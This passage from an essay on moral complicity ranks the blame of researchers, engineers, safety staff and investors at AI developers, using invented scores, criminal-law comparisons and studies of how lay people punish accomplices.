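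Shared purpose may do little to separate the groups. Almost nobody at a developer wants a catastrophe, and almost everyone shares its stated mission, usually some version of making advanced AI go well. That mission isn't wrongful, so sharing it shouldn't add to anyone's blame. Sharing the aim of training and releasing powerful systems even though the people at risk haven't agreed could add to it. A capabilities researcher or an engineer may well have that aim, while a safety researcher might prefer the company to wait. An investor may care only about her return, like the doctor who sold the wife her sleeping pills for a fee.

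Suppose the capabilities researcher and the engineer score 0.3 for shared purpose, the safety researcher and the investor score 0.1, and all four are fully responsible. Under the revised formula, in which shared purpose multiplies contribution, the engineer moves ahead of the safety researcher with equal weights, by 57.4 to 49.5, and the order is otherwise unchanged. With half the weight on centrality, the whole order stays the same.

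Attitudes probably differ more within each group than between groups. An engineer determined to beat rival companies whatever the danger might score 0.5 for shared purpose. With equal weights, her blame would be 66.3, above the 61.7 of a capabilities researcher who didn't share the aim at all.

### Whether job titles are the right thing to rank

People with the same title can also contribute very different amounts. The next table scores four people who differ from the typical members of their groups. These scores are also invented and appear in the same order, from centrality to responsiveness.

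| Person | Scores | Equal weights | Half the weight on centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior capabilities researcher | 3, 60, 30, 80, 5, 50 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| Engineer who alone can run a training cluster | 70, 60, 40, 80, 10, 80 | 56.7 | 62.0 |
| Safety lead who approves releases, but whom executives can overrule | 50, 85, 60, 60, 60, 70 | 64.2 | 58.5 |
| Passive index-fund holder | almost 0, 5, 10, 80, 0, 0 | 15.8 | 9.5 |

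The junior researcher runs experiments that other people choose, and the company could replace her within weeks. She scores below the typical member of all four groups under both sets of weights. The capabilities researcher's first place therefore applies to senior people, not to everyone on their teams.

The engineer is the only person who can keep an unusually large cluster working. Without her, training would stop for months. She has almost no say in what the company trains, but when centrality carries half the weight, she scores higher than anyone else in either table. If she also wanted the company to win the race at any cost, she would be close to the case that *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* treats as deserving maximal blame, in which someone knowingly and voluntarily makes an essential contribution and fully shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

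If the release that the safety lead approves is wrongful, she scores higher than the senior capabilities researcher under both sets of weights. Some staff who only study risks may contribute nothing, so the "safety staff" group covers almost the whole range of possible blame.

The index-fund holder makes practically no difference to the company, yet with equal weights her score is a quarter of the senior capabilities researcher's. Nearly all of her score comes from temporality, because she pays into her pension every month. The same fault in averaging made the T-shirt purchase look worse than the sale to the militia. Multiplying by centrality would reduce her score almost to zero. So would a low score for responsibility, if she never chose the fund and doesn't know what it holds.

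Lawford-Smith also asks whether people may take a small risk of contributing to injustice, a question that applies to the saver. A strict view forbids any such risk, while a more moderate view allows a minor one for the sake of something morally important. Lawford-Smith observes that shopping rarely qualifies. Saving for old age is more likely to, so the saver could be acting rightly even if she is slightly to blame.

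Job titles are a useful first guess, especially for capabilities researchers, whose work almost always makes models more capable. But the scores depend more on how hard someone is to replace and whether they have a say in what the company trains or releases. Most employees would learn more about their own position from a ranking based on those two facts than from a ranking of departments.

### How criminal law ranks helpers

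The ranking can be compared with criminal law, because legislators have had to decide how much to punish people who help with other people's crimes. The comparison applies only to the order of the groups, since an act can be morally wrong without being a crime.

Germany's *Criminal Code* (1998) separates participants in an offence by what they do. Joint offenders are each punishable as offenders. An abettor, who induces another person to commit the offence, faces the same penalty as the offender. For an aider, who intentionally assists someone else's intentional offence, the court must apply a reduced range of penalties. The Code also requires each person's penalty to reflect their own guilt, regardless of the guilt of the others.

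This supports Lepora and Goodin's decision to put executives above people who only contribute, and it leaves room to grade those contributors. But it could place the investor much higher than the equal-weights ranking does. If the executives had already decided to build a dangerous system and she only paid for it, she would resemble an aider. If her offer of money persuaded them to build it, she would resemble an abettor, and German law would put her on the same level as the executives. The formula could reflect some of this by raising her scores for centrality and planning, but it would still treat her as only a contributor.

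The Code also covers sincere mistakes. People who don't realise that their act is unlawful are not guilty if they couldn't have avoided the mistake. If they could have, the court may reduce the penalty but doesn't have to. Under Lepora and Goodin's threshold, culpable ignorance counts the same as knowledge, so sincerity doesn't reduce the blame of a capabilities researcher who carelessly concludes that the risk is acceptable. The German rule seems better here, because someone who ought to have known is usually less to blame than someone who did know.

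The US Model Penal Code is a greater challenge to ranking helpers at all. *§ 30.09 Model Penal Code* explains that a person can be guilty through "the conduct of another person for which he is legally accountable". An accomplice is liable for the offence itself, so the law does not distinguish between a capabilities researcher, an engineer and an investor once each counts as an accomplice. Bazargan-Forward quotes a similar federal statute, under which anyone who aids or induces a federal offence "is punishable as a principal".

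However, the American approach is stricter about who counts as an accomplice. *§2.06. Liability for Conduct of Another; Complicity*, a Marshall Islands statute with nearly the same wording as the Model Penal Code, begins its definition of an accomplice with the person's purpose. Many AI staff would lack the required purpose, so the law would not treat them as accomplices. Lepora and Goodin would call them complicit but give some of them very little blame.

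American law also brings some grading back at sentencing. According to *Justice, Liability, and Blame* (Robinson and Darley, 1995), the US Sentencing Commission introduced broad categories that take account of how much each person contributed. So American practice still allows punishment to be graded, even though the Model Penal Code contradicts a graded ranking of guilt.

### How lay people punish helpers

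Robinson and Darley also asked ordinary people to sentence an accomplice. In their story, an unhappy wife shoots at her husband, and a friend helps her in a way that differs between versions. Participants chose from a scale on which 4 meant six months in prison, 6 meant three years, 9 meant thirty years and 10 meant life. They gave the wife about 10 when she killed him and about 7.5 when she missed. The table covers versions in which he dies.

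| What the friend does | Average score | Approximate sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Sets out to bring her a gun, but arrives too late | 1.15 | A few days |
| Encourages her | 4.15 | Seven months |
| Tells her where to buy a gun | 6.15 | Three and a half years |
| Gives her his gun | 9.18 | Thirty years |
| Gives her a gun and teaches her to shoot | 9.32 | Thirty years |
| Devises a plan to make the killing look like an accident | 9.18 | Thirty years |

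These results support grading contributors by how much they help and putting the principal above all of them. But punishment levels off as help becomes more important. Participants thought the friend's help was more important when he had to teach the wife to shoot, yet they barely increased his sentence. They also didn't punish the planner more than the man who supplied the gun. If people judged AI developers the same way, a lead investor would not rank above a capabilities researcher merely because the investor was harder to replace. That counts against giving centrality half the weight. It also means the capabilities researcher's lead might disappear if people thought all four groups gave substantial help.

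Participants also took results into account, whereas Lepora and Goodin would judge the friend by what he could foresee. Most participants found him not liable when he arrived too late with the gun. When he gave necessary help but the wife missed, his score fell from 9.32 to 7.29. Lay people might therefore be lenient towards everyone at an AI developer as long as no catastrophe happens.

One version of the story didn't fit the pattern. In it, the friend warned the wife that her husband was about to leave town, and she killed him before he could go. Participants thought this was substantial help, but they gave the friend a sentence of only about two years. Robinson and Darley could not explain the mismatch, so something besides the amount of help must influence these judgements.

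A second set of studies compares several helpers in one crime. *Principals and Accessories in Capital Felony-Murder* (Finkel and Smith, 1993) used a case based on two brothers who helped their father escape from an Arizona prison. During the escape, the father and his cellmate killed a family whose car they had stolen. Mock jurors considered the cellmate and three sons who played different parts in the crime. When jurors judged all four together, 72 per cent sentenced the cellmate to death, and none sentenced any of the sons to death.

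This is strong evidence that people distinguish the person who kills from those who help, but the evidence that they distinguish among helpers is weaker. When jurors judged each defendant separately, 35 per cent convicted the getaway driver of felony-murder (a death caused during another serious crime). The figure was 60 per cent for each of the other two sons, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant. In an earlier experiment by Finkel and Duff with four robbers, the conviction rate rose more steadily, from 18 per cent for the getaway driver to 26 for the lookout, 54 for an accomplice at the scene and 77 for the gunman. Together, the two studies support ranking executives above the four groups more clearly than they support any particular order among the four.

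The number of people who act together also affects how harshly each is judged. Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*, asked about 1,000 people to judge someone who let a friend go climbing in a faulty harness. When the friend died, participants punished her less if she had acted in a group than if she had acted alone. They didn't punish group members less when the person meant to kill the friend but failed. Lay people might therefore judge one of a thousand employees less harshly than a single lead investor, but perhaps only after a catastrophe. AI staff who know about a risk but don't want any harm fit neither scenario exactly.

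The studies also bear on whether proximity should put the employees above the investor. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024) described a man, Adam, who instructs Ben to attack Veronica. When she died from the attack, participants rated Ben at 91 out of 100 for blame and Adam at 83. In a second experiment, some participants read that she survived the attack but later died in a fall down the stairs caused by her injured leg. Their blame ratings for the two men did not differ significantly.

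Everyone at an AI developer is some distance from a possible catastrophe, so the second version is the closer comparison. It suggests people may not care much whether a contributor wrote the code or paid for it. The evidence is weak, because only about 50 people read that version and the experiment didn't establish that distance had reduced the gap between the two men. One reason it might, according to Bazargan-Forward, is that someone who commits a terrible act face to face with the victim shows a viciousness that a more distant helper may lack. Neither researchers nor investors face the people they put at risk.

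In a third experiment, by contrast, participants were more lenient towards Adam when he hadn't intended Veronica's death, whatever Ben had intended. People might be similarly lenient towards a lead investor who urges a company to move faster but doesn't want anyone to be harmed.
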